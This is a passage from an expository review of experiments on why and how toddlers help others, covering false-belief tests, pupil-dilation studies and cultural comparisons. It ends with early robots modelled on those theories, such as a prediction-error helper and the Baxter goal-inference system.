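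Before adding the third box, Priewasser and colleagues repeated the original experiment with advice from Buttelmann. The 28 children tended to choose as the original children had, but the evidence was weak. Priewasser and colleagues write that the data "do not clearly speak against the null-hypothesis", which is that the two conditions make no difference. Two children first opened the empty box, gleefully showed the adult that it was empty, and then went to the caterpillar. Both had chosen wrongly under the original scoring, which counts only the first box a child touches.

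In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues review the other attempts to repeat the finding. Two more teams found that children behaved differently in the two conditions but did not reliably choose the right box in each. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois (2018) could not reproduce the effect at all. When the man was mistaken, 37% of the children in their first experiment and 58% in their second chose the caterpillar's box. Neither figure was significantly above chance. The original 72% came from only 25 infants, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from about half to nearly 90%. That range includes the 58% but not the 37%.

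Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate replied that Crivello and Poulin-Dubois had put the boxes much closer to the children, who may have grabbed one on impulse. The success rate did rise when the boxes were slightly farther away. But Poulin-Dubois and colleagues answered that impulsive children would often touch both boxes at once, and few children did. They added that Crivello and Poulin-Dubois seated children at a table because making them walk to the boxes had led many to drop out of the original study. The first experiment by Crivello and Poulin-Dubois also tested more children with the mistaken man than the original did (41 compared with 25), so it was not too small.

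Poulin-Dubois and colleagues say that the original result might have been a fluke, and they regard the question of whether infants understand false beliefs as open. Experiments that measure how long infants look at a mistaken person have had similar problems. In one, a toy crane replaced the person and the infants' looking followed the same pattern, even though adults in the study did not attribute any beliefs to the crane.

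A child may not need the idea of a false belief to help. Knowing only that the man did not see the caterpillar move is reason enough to show him where it is. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues note that this simpler understanding, of who knows something and who doesn't, would explain the difference between conditions that several laboratories have found. Teleology would explain it too. On either explanation, the children are using something that happened before the tug, which is inconsistent with the signal reading. The trick might also have made the caterpillar more exciting to fetch, in which case the children were not thinking about the man at all.

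### Who is stuck, and why

In the usual control condition, a man throws his marker down. He neither needs help nor wants the marker, so the condition cannot separate needing help from wanting an object. Paulus therefore staged six tasks in which two women wanted the same kind of thing at the same time, but only one needed help. The women kept their words and expressions alike. In one task, both sat at xylophones and reached for a drumstick that had fallen between their tables. One had more drumsticks beside her, and the other had none. In another, each woman dropped a spoon into a box, but only one box had a hole big enough for a hand.

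The 51 older children, about three and a half years old, helped the stuck woman in 88 trials and the other woman in 62. The 48 younger children, about 19 months old, helped the stuck woman in 30 trials and the other woman in 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the age groups was significant.

Paulus concludes that one-and-a-half-year-olds do not yet base their help on need. However, the younger children helped in only about a quarter of the trials, and 28 of the 48 never helped. Paulus thinks the sample was large enough that the study was unlikely to miss an effect by chance, but the evidence about whom the children preferred to help comes only from the 20 who helped.

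The test also demands more than understanding what someone wants. Both women want a drumstick, so a child who gives it to either of them helps her get what she wants. To favour the one who is stuck, the child has to compare the two and work out which could manage alone. Paulus acknowledges that the younger children may have seen each woman's need without being able to compare them, but treats this as speculation until someone tests it. In the three tasks where one woman had spare items, the younger children gave to her 28 times and to the other woman 17 times, perhaps because they liked putting similar things together.

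In *How can I help?*, Bridgers, Altman and Gweon (2017) tested whether children fit their help to the cause of a failure when only one person needs help and her goal is obvious. An experimenter and a child explored three identical-looking toys, each with a yellow button on one side and a red button on the other. The yellow button played music on two of the toys and did nothing on the third. None of the red buttons worked.

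A second adult, who had missed all this, came in, said that she loved music and picked a toy. For half of the 52 children, aged between two and four, the toys lay yellow side up. She pressed the yellow button and nothing happened, so she must have picked the broken toy. For the other half, the toys lay red side up. She pressed the red button and nothing happened, but this time she had probably pressed the wrong button. In both cases she then asked for help, with the toy she had picked on one side and the remaining two on the other.

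When the person's toy was broken, 19 of 26 children went to the other toys. When she had pressed the wrong button, 19 of 26 went to the toy she had been using. In the wrong-button group, all 25 children whose actions were visible on the recording showed her a yellow button, although they had to turn a toy over to do so.

The woman's failure looked much the same in both versions. She pressed a button once and no music played, so the children had to combine what they saw with what they already knew about the toys. Their choices show that children of this age can diagnose a problem, which is one part of helping. Bridgers and colleagues found no clear improvement between ages two and four, so the ability may begin earlier. They point out that a child need only realise that the woman doesn't know how the toys work, which doesn't require an understanding of false beliefs. The study also doesn't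 show that the children cared about her goal, because a child who just wanted to hear the music would make the same choices.

### From answering a reach to serving a goal

Other experiments that Hobbs and Spelke cite point to a change during the second year. In one, 18-month-olds gave an adult the food she had shown she liked, even if they preferred another, while 14-month-olds gave her the food they liked themselves. Later work found that the older toddlers' success was fragile. In another experiment, an adult repeatedly took dull toys from a jar that held mostly interesting ones. Children aged 22 months inferred that she liked the dull toys and gave her one when she asked, but 16-month-olds did not reliably do so.

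Younger toddlers seem to see goals and not only arm movements, judging by how 14-month-olds respond when they merely watch someone reach. Hobbs and Spelke consider several explanations for why those children still give the person the wrong toy. They may not expect a person to go on wanting the same thing once the scene has changed. They may not yet understand that helping means serving someone else's goal. Or they may be unable to recall what they saw earlier while deciding what to do.

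That last possibility makes the two readings less opposed than they seem. A reach is a signal, but it is also evidence of a goal, and it is the easiest evidence to use because the child can still see it while deciding what to do. When 18-month-olds open the cabinet for a man with full hands, they are probably using his earlier trip as well as the bump. Two-year-olds can use a choice that someone made before the toys disappeared from her view. These ages are rough because they depend on which children each team tested and how hard each task was in other respects.

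It is less clear whether the toddlers who understand people best also help most. Paulus cites a study in which infants' grasp of goals at seven months did not predict their helping at 18 months. Brazzelli, Pepe and Grazzani (2022), in *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood*, tested 127 Italian children aged two to three. Those who better understood other people's minds scored higher on a set of helping, sharing and comforting tasks, and differences in language and in knowledge of emotions did not fully account for this. But the score combines all three kinds of task, and in both helping tasks the adult reached for an object in plain view, a problem that 14-month-olds can often help with.

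Understanding the person's goal should matter more when the person is reaching for the wrong thing or has stopped trying. A child who keeps the goal in mind can still help after the person stops reaching, while a child who responds only to reaches has no cue to follow. A child who understands the goal may even give the person something other than what they asked for. Warneken's review describes three-year-olds who handed an adult an intact cup when the one the adult requested had a hole in it.

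## Why toddlers help

To help someone, a toddler needs a motive as well as an understanding of what the person wants, and psychologists disagree about what that motive is. Toddlers may be concerned about the person. They may feel an urge to finish any action they see someone fail to finish. Or they may enjoy doing things with adults, and have learned at home that handing over dropped objects is one way to do that.

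A child could have all three motives at once. Any of them could lead a child to return a marker the man is reaching for and ignore one he has thrown away, so this behaviour isn't evidence for one motive over another. Evidence for one motive counts against another only when the two would lead to different behaviour.

### Concern for the person

A more cynical explanation is that toddlers help to get something in return. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested this with 36 German children. Each child first saw a machine that jingled when someone dropped a toy cube into it. A woman at a desk then dropped things such as pens and paper balls and reached for them. When children helped, the woman gave 12 of them a cube for the machine and told them it was for helping. She thanked and praised another 12, and took the object from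 the remaining 12 without a word.

Once a child had helped five times, a second phase began in which nobody got a cube or praise. Helping also became less convenient, because there was a toy instrument across the room that lit up and played tunes. In about three quarters of trials, the child was playing with it when the woman dropped something. The children whose earlier help she had met with silence helped in 89% of these trials and the children she had praised helped in 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The children she had rewarded with cubes helped in only 53%.

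Psychologists call this pattern the overjustification effect. Rewarding people for something they already like doing can make them less keen to do it for its own sake. A reward can only undermine a motive that already exists, so Warneken and Tomasello concluded that toddlers have a motive of their own for helping. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports a similar effect on sharing.

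Disappointment might also explain the drop. The rewarded children had learned to expect a cube, and no longer getting one might have put them off helping without changing their original motive. The sample consisted of keen helpers, because another 18 children never reached the second phase: they would not leave their parent, never helped or helped too rarely. Warneken and Tomasello accept that a reward might work on a child who has little wish to help. Neither point affects the 89%, which shows that these toddlers would repeatedly interrupt their play to help someone who had never thanked them.

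However, doing something for its own sake differs from doing it for someone else's sake. In the classic demonstration of the overjustification effect, children aged three to five who liked to draw did so less after experimenters rewarded them for it. This doesn't show that the children had been drawing out of concern for others. A toddler who finds it fun to hand things to adults could likewise lose interest once adults start rewarding it.

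Toddlers' willingness to help also has limits. Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010) set up a situation in which a child could help only by temporarily giving up a treasured belonging, such as a favourite hair clip. Children of 18 months rarely did so. Children of 30 months were more willing, though less than when they could help without giving up something of their own.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, looked for concern by measuring children's pupils, which widen with arousal, whether pleasant or unpleasant. If seeing someone in need widens a toddler's pupils, they should narrow once the person gets help. A child who is concerned about the person should be satisfied whoever gives the help, but one who wants to be the helper should be satisfied only by giving it.

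Thirty-six two-year-olds sat on a parent's lap in front of the window of a large playhouse. A screen in the window showed a man inside, who dropped the last can he needed for a tower, or the crayon he was drawing with, and reached for it. The parent then carried the child into the house, where the same man sat reaching for the object. What happened next differed between three groups of 12:

- The parent let go of the child, who was free to help. Ten of the 12 did.
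- The parent held the child back, and nobody helped.
- The parent held the child back, and another adult picked up the object for the man.

An eye tracker measured the children's pupils just before and after each visit. The children watched the same pattern of bubbles both times, so that differences in light would not affect the result. When nobody had helped, the pupils were 11% wider after the visit than before it. They were 4% wider whether the child or the other adult had helped. The pupils did not shrink on average in any group, so "the arousal eased" means that it rose less.

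Parents held back both the children who saw no help and those who saw another adult help, so frustration at being held back cannot explain the result. It also counts against the idea that toddlers help mainly to get credit. But each group had only 12 children, so the matching 4% figures are compatible with a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction. The children may have had some preference for doing the job themselves that the experiment was too small to detect.

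Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) argue in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* that the finding fits every serious account of why toddlers help. Surprise, attention and the effort of remembering something also widen pupils, and a child who has just left before the problem was solved may still be keeping it in mind. A child who wants to see actions finished would be calmer once the man had his can. A child who wants to join in might settle down once someone else had picked it up, because the chance to join in had gone. This last explanation is the least convincing, since the man whom nobody helped also stopped reaching before the child left, although his can was still on the floor.

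Hepach and colleagues anticipated the objection about unfinished actions. The man never went back to his tower or drawing after he got the object, so his larger task was incomplete, yet the children's arousal stayed lower. This only partly answers the objection, because getting a can is itself a small action, which he had completed.

Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment, in which children of 18 and 25 months were more likely to help a person they felt sympathy for. A child can feel such sympathy after seeing someone else mistreat the person. A child who only wanted to see actions completed should be equally likely to help anyone.

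Later pupil studies have both strengthened and weakened the case that toddlers help out of concern for others. In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016), Hepach, Vaish and colleagues showed 64 children an adult who responded to another adult's need in the wrong way. The children's arousal rose, but not in a control scene that involved no social need. This suggests that toddlers are not just trying to put things back in order.

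Another experiment led two- and three-year-olds to believe that they had spilled water on an experimenter's toy playground. Some handed her a towel to mop it up. Others reached for the towel, but another adult gave it to her instead. Those children's pupils were wider afterwards than the pupils of children who had handed it over themselves, although the experimenter got her towel in both cases.

Pletti and colleagues count this as direct evidence against concern for the person. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed it to guilt. That is a reasonable reply, because someone who has caused damage may want to repair it personally and still care about the victim. Still, toddlers are not always as content to let someone else help as the playhouse experiment suggested. Pletti and colleagues also note that each of these studies used a new procedure, so nobody had directly repeated any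 of the results.

### A pull toward finishing other people's goals

One theory of concern for others is that people share another person's feelings by matching that person's movements and expressions to their own. If helping depended on this, infants should not help something without a body like theirs. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) gave 60 infants aged 17 months a chance to help a yellow ball.

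The yellow ball had two fabric eyes but no limbs. A hidden experimenter moved it around a table by sliding a magnet underneath. A barrier of three wooden blocks divided the table. On the far side, a pink ball sat on a pink patch, next to an empty yellow patch that seemed to be the yellow ball's place. The yellow ball travelled up and down the barrier and then knocked into it repeatedly. After five knocks, the parent moved the infant close enough to touch the ball. In the control condition, the ball made the same movements, but only the middle block was there, so the ball could have gone around it on either side but didn't.

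Infants lifted the ball past the barrier in 15% of trials when the barrier was complete and in 5% of control trials, when it was incomplete. The difference is statistically significant, but small and somewhat fragile. 12 of 30 infants lifted the ball past at least once with the complete barrier, compared with 7 of 30 in the control, a gap that chance could easily produce. But the control may have been too strict. When Kenward and Gredebäck showed films of both versions to 14 adults, about two thirds thought the ball in the control was also trying to get past. If some infants thought so too, the two conditions would have been more alike.

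The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that infants can help without matching the recipient's body to their own. We can't tell from it whether they cared about the ball. Infants find social meaning in the movements of simple shapes, so they may have felt something for a ball that seemed to be struggling. Kenward and Gredebäck suggest that the infants may instead have caught the ball's goal the way people catch a yawn. Psychologists call this goal contagion. In one experiment, adults who had read a short story about someone trying to make money worked harder to earn money themselves.

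The infants' behaviour did not fit contagion well. If the ball's goal had primed them to act like the ball, they should sometimes have slid it back and forth or knocked it into the blocks, especially in the control condition, where nothing obviously needed fixing. They did so in only 6% of trials in each condition.

Contagion also has trouble with the marker scene, because a child who caught the man's goal of getting the marker might keep it.

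A revised version, which its proponents call goal slippage, avoids this problem by proposing that the child represents only an outcome, such as the marker ending up in the man's hand, and not whose goal it is. Picturing the outcome activates some of the same processes in the child that would produce it, so the child acts to bring it about. On this view, the child needs no separate wish to help, because its motive is the same one that drives it to finish a tower of its own.

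A similar idea is that infants help in order to reduce prediction error. It also doesn't require them to care about anyone, and engineers have since built it into robots.

Goal slippage would explain why toddlers help quickly and without reward, but it also implies that imagining an event creates an impulse to make it happen. People imagine events all the time without acting on them, so something must usually hold that impulse back. A full explanation would have to identify what that is and why it doesn't stop toddlers from helping. The child would also still have to work out which outcome the person wants.

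In some helping tasks, researchers cannot tell whether a child is helping a person or just finishing an action. When a book slides off a man's stack and a toddler puts it back on top, the child may be helping him or just completing the stack. Vreden and colleagues addressed this in their study of Ugandan and British infants, where an experimenter dropped plastic cups while building a tower. They counted returning a cup to her as help, but not putting it on the tower.

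Children's help for robots raises the same question about the recipient as the yellow ball. Martin and colleagues (2020) found that three-year-olds would fetch an out-of-reach object for a small humanoid robot. They were about as willing to help a neutral robot as a friendly one, and it made no clear difference whether the robot seemed to act on its own. This shows that young children will help something that isn't human, but the study is weak evidence about why they do. The children may have thought every version of the robot had wants and feelings. They may also have seen a chance to play with it.

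### Joining in and learned routines

Toddlers often join in with what others are doing even when nobody has failed at anything. Rheingold reported in 1982 that they readily take part when adults do housework. She and later researchers noted that toddlers can be so eager that parents save chores for nap time or invent pretend work to keep them busy. Rheingold and colleagues later found that two-year-olds even enjoy carrying out instructions. Carpendale, Kettner and Audet (2015) therefore ask, in the title of a paper, whether toddlers' helping is really "interest in others' activity".

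On this account, handing back a marker is one of many ways to get involved with an adult, and much of a toddler's experience would encourage it. In a study of 40 mothers and their babies at five, eight and ten months, the mothers held out a hand, made give-me gestures and asked for objects. Babies whose mothers did this more handed over more objects. Dahl (2015) found that families in the United States commonly encourage children between 11 and 25 months to help around the house, and praise them when they do. A toddler who sees a stranger reach for a marker may therefore take the outstretched arm as the start of a familiar game.

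Researchers often play with a child for a few minutes before a helping experiment so that the child feels at ease. Barragan and Dweck (2014) tested whether this play affects the result. With some one- and two-year-olds, the adult rolled a ball back and forth with the child. With others, the adult sat beside the child and played with a separate set of toys. The children who had taken turns with the adult were significantly more likely to help afterwards. In a second experiment, they were also more likely to help an adult who had not been part of the game.

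Some of the helping in other experiments, where rates are high, may therefore depend on the warm-up. It is less clear what the game changed. Taking turns may put children in the mood for more joint activity. It may also give them the sense that people look after one another, which is closer to concern. The effect extended to a second adult, so liking one playmate probably doesn't fully explain it. Goal slippage doesn't predict any difference, because an unfinished action looks the same after either kind of play.

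The strongest evidence that toddlers help because they want to join in comes from the 2016 paper by Hepach and colleagues, although they did not intend it to support that explanation. In its other experiment, an adult dropped something needed for a task, and two-year-olds whose pupils had widened more were quicker to pick up an object. As Pletti and colleagues point out, 12 objects lay on the floor and only half were relevant to the task. Wider pupils predicted how quickly a child picked something up, but not whether the first object was a useful one. Children also kept collecting objects after they had picked up all the useful ones. That looks more like a tidying game with an adult than an effort to meet the adult's need, though a two-year-old could want to help without being sure which objects were useful.

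*Toddlers Help Anonymously* reports that 18-month-olds were no less likely to help when the recipient was away and would not know who had done it. This finding and the evidence that two-year-olds are calmer after someone else has helped are hard to explain if toddlers help only to do something with an adult. Supporters of that explanation can reply that a child who has been playing with someone may feel that the game continues after the person leaves the room. A child who has learned a routine of putting things right might also follow it alone.

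Pletti and colleagues also argue that the adults' prompting seems to draw the help out. In most of the studies they discuss, the adult gave stronger and stronger hints, and many children acted only after several of them. But many toddlers do not need a hint beyond the failed attempt. In the playhouse, the children who helped took about six seconds on the first occasion and four on the second. In the 2006 experiment with the marker and the cabinet, most help came before the man had looked at the child.

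### Do toddlers learn to help?

"Spontaneous" can mean that nobody asked for the help at the time, or that nobody had taught the child to give it. The laboratory experiments support the first meaning. *The roots of human altruism* (2009) goes further and proposes that infants are "naturally altruistic", with upbringing becoming important as they grow older. It argues in part that children of 14 months have had little time to learn from rewards. But if parents are already asking for help and praising it by then, as Dahl found, the age at which helping appears cannot show whether children learned to help, and comparing families is more informative.

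*Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* (Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) followed 43 infants in and around the English city of York and 39 in a farming district of western Uganda. When the infants were 18 months old, more than 80% of the Ugandan mothers said they expected their child to help, compared with about a third of the British mothers. But the British mothers did more to encourage helping. They used an average of about five of the six methods the researchers asked about, such as showing a child how to help or giving praise afterwards, while the Ugandan mothers averaged between two and three.

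At 18 months, each infant watched an adult drop a bottle or the lid of a jar. In one version, the adult said "Oops" and reached for it. In the control, the adult said "There", dropped it on purpose and turned to something else. Many infants took part once with an experimenter and once with their mother.

| Who dropped the object, and how | Ugandan infants who returned it | British infants who returned it |
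|---|---|---|
| Experimenter, by accident | 64% | 48% |
| Experimenter, on purpose | 11% | 24% |
| Mother, by accident | 74% | 72% |
| Mother, on purpose | 11% | 56% |

Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues classed infants as helpers only if they returned the object after the accident and left it alone in the control. By that measure, the Ugandan infants were more likely to help than the British infants. With the mothers, however, infants in the two groups were almost equally likely to return an object the mother wanted. The groups differed on the measure because 14 of the 25 British infants also returned an object their mother had dropped on purpose.

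Concern for their mother can't easily explain that, because she did not appear to want the object. An unfinished goal can't explain it either. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues think the infants were probably following a routine of picking things up, since tidying was the chore British mothers most often said their infants helped with. A child who returns everything may still notice when someone is in need, but this test can't detect that.

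Within the British group, infants whose mothers used more kinds of encouragement were more likely to be helpers. But British infants helped less than Ugandan infants, even though British mothers used more kinds of encouragement. Within the Ugandan group, the amount of encouragement made no detectable difference, but infants helped more if their mothers had placed a higher value on goals such as obedience and harmony when the child was 11 months old. The factors linked to helping within a community may therefore differ from those linked to differences between communities. Rural Ugandan and urban British families also differ in income, number of older siblings and much else.

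Vreden and colleagues found a more consistent pattern within groups. They asked each mother to get her 16-month-old to put a cup, a toy shovel and a small sieve into a box. They rated how firm (serious and insistent) she was and, separately, how much she pleaded, asked politely or gave reasons. They compared these ratings with how often the infants helped an experimenter unasked.

In rural Uganda, urban Uganda and northern England alike, infants with firmer mothers helped more, both when their mothers asked and when nobody did. Each extra point on the four-point firmness scale was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of helping unasked. Nearly all the British mothers pleaded and explained, but this made no detectable difference to how much their infants helped. It was too uncommon in Uganda to test.

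Mothers' firmness did not fully explain the differences between groups. Rural Ugandan infants gave the most unrequested help, even after the researchers adjusted for this firmness. Urban Ugandan and British infants did not differ reliably in how much they gave. When mothers asked for help with the box, the British infants did best, although their mothers were the least firm. Vreden and colleagues suggest that putting toys in a box was a familiar game for British infants, while Ugandan infants were more used to serious requests.

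These studies cannot show that firm instructions cause infants to help. A mother may ask more of a child who is eager to help, and families differ in other ways that could affect both the instructions and the helping. *Culture-Specific Socialization in the First Year Predicts Infants' Prosocial Development* (Koester, Periard and colleagues, 2025) links what German and Japanese mothers did in the first year to how their children behaved at the end of the second. The mothers could not have been responding to helping that came later, but they may well have been responding to how their babies already behaved.

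Dahl and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause. They found that explicit encouragement increased simple helping in the younger infants they tested.

Vreden and colleagues also had no control condition like the one in the York study. Some infants with firm mothers may have learned to hand over whatever falls on the floor. That would raise their scores without making them more attentive to what people need.

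Well before toddlers turn two, their upbringing evidently affects how much they help, which is earlier than the claim about natural altruism suggests. Parents may still be building on a motive that children already have. In *Beyond dichotomies*, Kartner (2018) describes early helping as the joint product of children's own inclinations and the way mothers and others structure their experience. Mothers' reports about slightly older children fit this view. *Cultural variation in the early development of initiative in children's prosocial helping* reports interviews with 64 mothers in the United States, some of Mexican heritage and others middle-class European American. The mothers said that most two- and three-year-olds helped at home on their own initiative, and that children in the two communities differed more by age six or seven.

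### Which findings separate the accounts

The best-known results do the least to settle the argument. The table compares what each account would lead one to expect.

| Finding | Concern for the person | Finishing a goal | Joining in or routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers return a dropped marker more often than a thrown one | Fits | Fits | Fits, if a reach looks like an invitation |
| Material rewards reduce later helping | Fits | Fits | Fits |
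| Pupils widen less if anyone helps the man | Fits | Fits | Fits only if the chance to join in has gone |
| Toddlers help someone who is out of the room | Fits | Fits | Fits a routine better than a wish for company |
| Infants lift a ball past a barrier | Fits if they think the ball has feelings | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Toddlers give more help to people they feel sympathy for | Fits | Does not fit | Fits poorly |
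| Toddlers help more after taking turns in a game | Fits if the game makes them care more | Does not fit | Fits |
| Two-year-olds go on to pick up objects nobody needs | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |
| British infants return what their mother dropped on purpose | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

None of these findings needs an urge to finish goals to explain it. Such an urge fits several results, but concern would explain most of them too, and the urge can't explain why toddlers help some people more than others. The best evidence for concern is that toddlers give more help to people they sympathize with, while their needless fetching best supports games and routines. Both explanations could easily be true of the same child, who might pick up a spoon out of habit at breakfast and out of concern when someone is upset.

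The accounts would be easier to distinguish if the recipient's wishes changed halfway through. Suppose the man loses interest in drawing while the child is on the way to his marker. A child who is concerned about him no longer has a reason to fetch it, but one who has taken on his goal should still want him to have it, and might even protest when he ignores it. Another good test is a goal that would harm the man, because a toddler who only enjoys taking part should help with that too. Pletti and colleagues propose giving the child a chance to play with the adult without helping. If toddlers help because they want company, many of them should play instead of fetching the marker.

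## Robots built on the toddler model

A written explanation of why toddlers help can have gaps that are hard to spot, but anyone who turns it into a program has to fill them before the program will run. Between 2009 and 2018, several teams built robots based on ideas from child psychology. These robots are old, so their success rates are a poor guide to what robots can do now. But each is simple enough that it is clear which steps of helping it could manage.

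### Acting when the next act is late

At Osaka University, Baraglia and colleagues wrote a program based on their proposal that infants help in order to reduce prediction error. The program has no instruction to help and gets no reward for helping. In the 2014 experiments, it had no body or camera, and the researchers described each scene to it in symbols such as "reach for", "grasp", "ball" and "closed box".

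The program learns from completed actions. It stores them as a tree in which each act branches into the acts that have followed it. After "reach for the ball" and "take it", for example, one branch might lead to "throw the ball" and another to "open the box" and then "put the ball inside". The program also counts how often each act occurs and records how long it usually lasts.

When someone begins a new action, the program goes through four steps:

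1. It finds the person's current act on the tree.
2. It predicts the next act, choosing the one that has most often followed. It skips any act whose objects are missing, so it won't predict putting a ball into an open box if the only box is closed.
3. It waits for as long as the current act usually lasts. If the predicted act still hasn't happened, the prediction error starts to rise.
4. If the error passes 0.6, the program performs the predicted act itself.

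The formula for the error, once the current act has gone on longer than usual, is:

PE = P × (1 − e^(−O)) × (1 − e^(T − t))

P is the probability of the predicted act, based on how often it has followed the current one. O is the number of times the program has observed the predicted act. T is the usual length of the current act in seconds, t is the time since the person began it, and e is the constant 2.718. Until t exceeds T, the error is zero.

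Both brackets lie between 0 and 1, so the error cannot exceed P. The bracket with O keeps the error low when the program has little experience of the predicted act. The bracket with t raises the error as the delay gets longer.

Suppose a person reaches for a ball, and reaching usually takes 2 seconds. The program has observed five such reaches, and a grasp followed four of them, so P is 0.8 and O is 4. The bracket with O comes to 0.98, so the error cannot exceed 0.79. When the grasp is one second late, the error is 0.50. When it is about 1.4 seconds late, the error reaches 0.6 and the program grasps the ball itself. If O were 1 and P were still 0.8, the error could not exceed 0.51, so the program would not act however long the person struggled.

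Baraglia and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold by trial and error. The threshold makes the program cautious, because it never helps with an act whose probability is 0.6 or less. If reaching has led to grasping a ball half the time and a mug the other half, the program does nothing. But P measures what usually comes next, which may not be what this person wants. Someone who stops halfway through a reach to answer a question produces the same error as someone whose arm is too short.

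### Why the predicted act often didn't help

Baraglia and colleagues tested the program on unfinished actions. They repeated the test after five different amounts of training.

| Training | Failed actions on which the program acted | Failed actions on which it helped | Average delay before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions, once each | 9.5% | 0% | 10.4 seconds |
| 6 actions, twice each | 33.3% | 7.1% | 9.7 seconds |
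| 8 actions, twice each | 45.2% | 11.9% | 6.8 seconds |
| 12 actions, three times each | 50.0% | 16.7% | 4.3 seconds |
| 14 actions, four times each | 54.8% | 19.0% | 3.6 seconds |

Experience made the program quicker and more useful, but even with the most training, only about a third of its acts helped. The percentages are consistent with 42 failed actions, of which the program acted on 23 and helped on 8.

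Poor prediction caused about a fifth of the other 15 failures. In the rest, the act that would have helped was different from the one the program predicted.

Doing someone's next act for them works only when it doesn't matter who does it, as with opening a closet or flipping a switch. When a person reaches for a ball and can't get to it, the program correctly predicts a grasp, waits, and then grasps the ball itself. Its prediction error disappears because the expected act has happened, but the robot has the ball and the person doesn't. The program doesn't distinguish between itself and the person, so it treats a grasp by either one as the same outcome.

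In the two-page paper *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (2015), Baraglia, Nagai and Asada proposed that the program predict a state of the world instead of an act. When a person reaches for a ball, the predicted state is that the hand and the ball are touching. The prediction error then lasts until they touch, no matter who moves them together. The robot treats the person's hand as another object, so if it has learned to bring two toys together, it could use the same movement to bring the ball to the hand.

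This is a sensible repair, but the paper gives only expected results. The predicted state, a hand touching a ball, is also the same whether the robot moves the ball or pulls the person's hand across the table, so the robot needs another way to choose between them. A year later, Baraglia still listed state prediction as a possible solution in his thesis, alongside giving the robot some ability to take the other person's perspective.

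The program in the thesis still predicts acts, but it learns from the robot's own actions instead of from watching others. The error formula no longer includes O, and the robot acts when the error passes 60% of P instead of a fixed 0.6. The new threshold removes most of the program's caution because the error is P multiplied by the bracketed term containing t. P therefore cancels out, and the robot acts about 0.9 seconds after the expected time, however unlikely the predicted act is. If two next acts are equally likely, it picks one at random.

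Baraglia tested this version on iCub, a humanoid robot with cameras for eyes. The robot first tried pushing and covering a toy car and a marker on a table. It remembered only pushing the car and covering the marker, because only those acts changed something. Five people unfamiliar with the study then started to push or cover these objects without finishing. Over ten trials, the robot finished the push 80% of the time and the covering every time, starting about five seconds after it recognised the person's movement. The error averaged about 0.27 when the robot stepped in, which was too low to have triggered the 2014 program.

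These rates are far better than 19%, but the tasks avoid the main problem, because a car ends up in the same place whoever pushes it. In a simulated experiment in the same thesis, where people reached for things they wanted to hold, the robot still ended up with the mug in its own hand.

In one of the iCub failures, a participant withdrew a hand and tried something else just as the error was passing the threshold. The robot went ahead with the act it had predicted earlier.

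### Planning for the result

*Affordance-Based Altruistic Robotic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Imre, Oztop and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that infers a person's goal and then makes its own plan to achieve it. The researchers used Baxter, a two-armed robot with a depth camera on its head. A person sat across a table from it and tried to pick up objects, stack them or put one inside another. Some objects were out of the person's reach.

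The robot infers the person's goal from the path of their hand and from affordances, meaning what a person can do with each object. For each object, the program calculates the path a hand would take to reach it and compares that with the path so far. If a hand holding a ball moves towards a basket and a cup lying on its side, the program favours the basket, because a ball can go into it but would fall off the cup.

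Baxter learned these affordances by pushing and grasping 28 objects, including boxes, cups and toy vegetables, in 417 arrangements. It learned to use an object's shape and size to predict what would happen. After training on nine tenths of the objects, it was right about the rest more than 90% of the time. It was better at judging whether an object could hold or support another than whether it would slide or roll, which depends partly on the material.

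Affordances matter most on a crowded table. In one test, the program used only the hand's path to choose among identical objects. With two objects 30 centimetres apart, it was nearly always right unless the hand stopped 40 centimetres short. With six objects 10 centimetres apart, it was right only when the hand was very close to its target. In another test, a person carried a ball towards an open box while the researchers added more and more objects. The program chose the box more reliably when it used affordances as well as the hand's path, but the researchers had made this easier by building in the assumption that one object would go inside another.

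The robot, Baxter, starts to help when the person's hand stops making progress towards the inferred goal for a fixed time. For example, someone may be holding a toy carrot but be unable to reach the box it should go on. If Baxter can reach the carrot, it takes the carrot from the person's hand and puts it on the box. Otherwise, it pushes the box towards the person. Both actions advance the goal without copying what the person was doing, which avoids the problem of the ball in the robot's hand.

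The first trials used 24 random scenes with six objects each, and the study's first author played the person. The robot inferred the goal correctly in about 96% of the scenes, but the two completed only about 71% of the tasks. Difficulty handling the objects caused six of the seven failures.

Ten people with no experience of such robots then tried ten tasks each. They had seen only a short video of the robot at work. Of the 100 attempts, 68 succeeded. The other 32 went wrong for these reasons:

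- The robot mishandled an object in 19 attempts, for example by knocking it over.
- The person and the robot failed to pass an object between them in 8.
- The robot misjudged where the object was meant to go in 4.
- It misjudged an affordance in 1.

Using the participants' questionnaires, the robot's logs and video recordings, the first author counted only 5 attempts in which the robot misread the person or the objects.

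The participants' ratings don't always match the count. They gave the robot's help an average of 3.4 out of 5. One woman held out an object for the robot to take, but her hand was beyond its reach, so it pushed the box to her and she dropped the object in. She rated this a failure, although the object ended up where she wanted it. Others gave high marks when the robot put an object on a stack and the stack fell over, because the robot had tried to do the right thing.

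The lowest ratings, averaging 2.2, were for a task with a soft toy eggplant. The participants could see that it would fit into the box if someone turned and squeezed it. The robot had learned that large things don't go into small gaps, and it couldn't turn or squeeze things, so it didn't help people who wanted to put the eggplant in the box.

Every task in these trials required something the person couldn't reach, so a stalled hand always meant that the person needed help. Imre and colleagues didn't test a case like the man who throws his marker down on purpose, so the trials don't show whether Baxter would have left a person alone if they had only paused.

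### Helping someone who is mistaken

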